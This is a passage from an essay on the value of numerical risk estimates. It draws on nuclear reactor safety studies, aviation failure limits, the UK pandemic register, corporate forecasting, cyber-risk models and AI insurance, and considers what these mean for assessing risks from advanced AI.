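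This history is good evidence that estimating probabilities can direct attention to a neglected danger. A register without likelihoods could have listed both small and large leaks, but the large ones would have looked worse. Analysts needed at least rough frequencies to see that small leaks mattered more. The history is much weaker evidence that numbers improve decisions, because the finding had been public for more than three years and hadn't prevented the accident. The regulator used the work it already had only after the accident, when investigators called for more probabilistic risk assessment.

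The headline figure fared worse than the ranking. In 1982 a contractor estimated the chance of severe core damage from events at working reactors between 1969 and 1979, and Purple (1982), in *Board Notification*, passed the result to the boards that decided on reactor licences. The other rows below are calculated from the published figures:

| Estimate | Chance per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study | 1 in 20,000 |
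| The same, with its stated factor of five | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 |
| From events in 1969–1979 | 1 in 590 to 1 in 220 |
| The same, if new safety measures removed 85% of the risk | 1 in 3,900 to 1 in 1,500 |

The estimate from events was 34 to 90 times the original one. Three events, including Three Mile Island, contributed much of the new estimate, and Purple stressed that it was not the regulator's official position. But Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* had concluded that the study's figure was probably 12 times too high. The two corrections differ by a factor of at least 400, although employees of the same company worked on both. Both analyses also found that the original error range was too narrow.

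### Safety goals after the accident

After Three Mile Island, the regulator also began to set numerical goals. In a 1986 policy, it set a goal that nuclear plants should add no more than 0.1% to the cancer deaths their neighbours would otherwise suffer. It proposed that the chance of a large release of radioactivity should be below one in a million per reactor per year. In 1990 it called a core damage probability below 1 in 10,000 a "very useful" benchmark for rules on preventing accidents.

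The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* records its decision that risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. Staff would use the safety goals to judge whether the rules as a whole were strict enough. Plants had to meet those rules even if their owners calculated a very low risk. The goals still affected decisions, mainly about whether existing plants had to install new safety equipment.

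Risk estimates have also led to specific precautions. Rasmussen's team identified a complete loss of electrical power as an important route to a meltdown, and the regulator adopted a rule on it in 1988, 13 years after the study. Touzet and colleagues credit risk modelling with part of the large improvement in safety in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. This is plausible, but training, equipment and inspection changed too, and there is no similar industry without risk models for comparison. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* warns that the good outcome makes the method's success look inevitable.

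### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators apply a numerical limit more directly. For large aircraft, a system failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a chance of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this limit from past accident rates. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which gives a limit of one in a billion per hour for each.

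The limit forces designers to justify their backup systems, but the strictest limit applies only if an engineer has first made a verbal judgement that a failure would be catastrophic. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of the 737 MAX's flight-control software as less severe than that, because it assumed that pilots would respond correctly. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A smaller permitted probability wouldn't have helped, because Boeing had chosen the wrong severity category.

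Aviation regulators also combine probabilities with a fixed rule that no single failure can be allowed to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. Touzet and colleagues found a similar mixture of fixed guarantees and probabilities in all five industries they compared, which also included finance, cybersecurity and submarines. They want the same for AI, but nobody can yet give comparable guarantees about the behaviour of an advanced model.

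AI also lacks much of what made the probabilities possible. Jackson and colleagues point out that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can specify and bound the ways a system might fail. A reactor can release large amounts of radioactivity only if its fuel melts, so Rasmussen's team could search for routes to that one event. They also had failure records for pumps and valves. An AI catastrophe could come through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or loss of control, and no single event is common to all these routes.

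Reactors also change more slowly than leading AI models, which developers replace within months. Yet even for reactors, Rasmussen's team refused to multiply their estimate by 1,000 to predict the risk in the year 2000, because future reactors would differ from those they had studied.

### Pandemics in the UK's register

A risk register can identify a danger but describe it too narrowly, as the UK's National Risk Register did before COVID-19. The 2017 edition, the last before the pandemic, listed pandemic influenza among the gravest risks, with up to 750,000 deaths. A separate entry for new infectious diseases projected several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths, but COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

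The UK government prepared mainly for influenza, following a pandemic strategy from 2011. It stockpiled antiviral drugs and protective equipment, but not the gowns that hospital staff needed in 2020. In 2016 officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and found that the country couldn't cope with a severe one. They still hadn't carried out many of the exercise's recommendations when COVID-19 arrived. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, and criticised the reliance on a single worst-case scenario for each risk.

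A more precise likelihood would probably not have changed this. The register already used numerical bands. As Sutherland and colleagues note, each band gave the chance of only one version of the event, a "reasonable worst-case scenario", so readers did not learn how much worse another version could be.

Suppose an outbreak of a new disease has a 10% chance of happening, and the risk register records an estimate of 100 deaths if it does. The expected toll is 10 deaths. But if one such outbreak in 50 would kill 200,000 people, that possibility alone adds 0.1 × 0.02 × 200,000 = 400 expected deaths, so almost all the expected harm lies outside the scenario in the register. Analysts who had to give probabilities for several levels of severity might notice this omission, though they could also give the worst level far too low a probability.

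Even that might not have been enough, because influenza had a high rating and a realistic death toll, and officials still left some of the preparations unfinished. Later editions list pandemics in general instead of influenza alone. The 2023 edition put the chance of a pandemic at 5–25% over five years and placed it in the highest severity category. The government also asks more outside experts to challenge its assessments. These changes deal with the narrow description, but departments can still leave their preparations unfinished.

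### Evidence from companies

Prediction markets provide the most careful evidence from inside companies. Employees trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price works as a probability or a forecast. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied markets at Google, Ford and a third, unnamed company. The markets' forecasts beat those of the companies' own experts, with a mean squared error as much as 25% lower. A 25% reduction makes a typical miss only about 13% smaller. Google's employees were too optimistic about their company, but the bias shrank as traders gained experience.

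Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied real companies forecasting things they cared about, such as vehicle sales, so their results are good evidence that numerical forecasts from many employees can beat an expert's forecast. But they measured accuracy, not profits or the quality of managers' choices, and they noted that companies had been slow to use prediction markets for decisions. The experts also gave numerical forecasts, so the comparison doesn't show that numbers work better than qualitative labels.

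Security teams can quantify cyber risk with Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which Jackson and colleagues call the most mature attempt to do so. Analysts estimate ranges for how often an organisation will face attacks, how likely each attack is to succeed and how much a successful one would cost. They then combine these ranges by simulation, as SaferAI does.

No controlled study appears to have tested whether companies that adopt FAIR lose less money or spend it more wisely. Companies that adopt it may also have better security teams to begin with, so simply comparing their losses with those of other companies would be misleading. Jackson and colleagues write that FAIR assumes fairly stable human attackers and does not account for AI systems that act on their own or improve quickly.

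### Insurers and AI

Insurers have a financial reason to estimate risk well, because they lose money if they charge too little and customers if they charge too much. In 2025, some began to sell policies for specific AI failures. Insurers at Lloyd's of London, for example, backed cover from the start-up Armilla for losses caused by chatbots that perform badly. Later that year, several large US insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. In January 2026, standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability insurance became available to insurers across the US.

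Insurers can therefore price some narrow AI risks, but many prefer to avoid the broad ones, partly because many customers use the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million and will rarely pay more than $20 million. If a single faulty model would cause all the losses at once, the expected payment is still $10 million, but there is a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. Even with an accurate probability for each customer, the insurer wouldn't know which of these situations it was in.

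Insurers refuse to cover a risk when they doubt they can limit their losses at a price customers would pay, so a refusal doesn't show that the risk is high. Premiums include expenses, profit and a reserve for bad years as well as expected losses, so nobody can work out the probability of a loss from the premium alone.

### How security professionals respond to numbers

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested how numerical probabilities affect decision-makers. They gave national security professionals hypothetical decisions about risky actions, with probabilities stated in numbers for some and in words for others. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support the risky action and more willing to gather information first. Many officials had feared that numbers would make leaders overconfident and too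 ready to act.

This is the most direct evidence on the question, because the researchers assigned the formats at random and the participants worked in the field. But more caution isn't always better. Waiting for information would be a mistake if a hostage were about to be moved, and a survey can't show how a choice would have turned out. The participants also answered alone, without the arguments, deadlines and rivalries of a real organisation.

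The same researchers found, however, that when professionals had to estimate the probabilities themselves, those who used numbers were more overconfident than those who used words, especially if their judgement was poor to begin with. The researchers thought that training might correct this. An organisation might therefore do well to show decision-makers numbers, but to take those numbers from people with training and a record of accuracy.

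### Costs and attempted remedies

The most obvious drawback of numerical estimates is the time they take. The Reactor Safety Study took 70 person-years and examined only two reactors in detail. The housing agency could save money by first working out the probability at which its decision would change, and paying for a careful estimate only if informed people disagreed about whether the risk was above or below that threshold.

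Koessler and colleagues feared that a numerical limit would tempt companies to produce low risk estimates. A nuclear case shows how hard this could be to detect. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the nuclear industry, compared plants of the same design and found one with a calculated risk 13 times another's. After a recalculation, the gap fell to a factor of two. The recalculation may have corrected an honest mistake, but a reader who saw only the final figure couldn't have known how much it had changed. The group also found that the industry's risk assessments assumed workers made far fewer mistakes than they did.

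Written estimates can create legal risks too. W. Kip Viscusi asked hundreds of mock jurors to decide cases against companies whose products had killed people. They tended to award larger punitive damages if the company had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the deaths it would prevent. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it not to make a calculation that could lead it to choose a safer design. Legally protecting honest estimates would reduce this problem, but a broad exemption could also shield a company that had knowingly accepted an outrageous risk.

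The nuclear regulator sent the Lewis review with every new copy of the Reactor Safety Study, so readers would see the criticism beside the figures. It ordered better outside review of risk assessments. It also refused to use the safety goals as licensing standards, which gave plant owners less reason to adjust their results.

It also began to check estimates against near misses. For the 1982 estimate, analysts screened about 19,400 reports of events at nuclear plants, examined more than 500 in detail and identified 169 that could have been steps towards severe core damage. For each, they estimated the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. If an event left only one safeguard, and that safeguard fails once in 20 attempts, the event counts as a twentieth of an accident.

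AI developers could also count incidents in which a model got past some of their safeguards as fractions of an accident. Ten incidents that each had a 5% chance of becoming an accident would count as half an accident, so analysts could learn about a rare disaster before it happened. They would still have to estimate how often the last safeguard fails, and they would need developers to report the incidents, as US nuclear plants already did in the 1970s.
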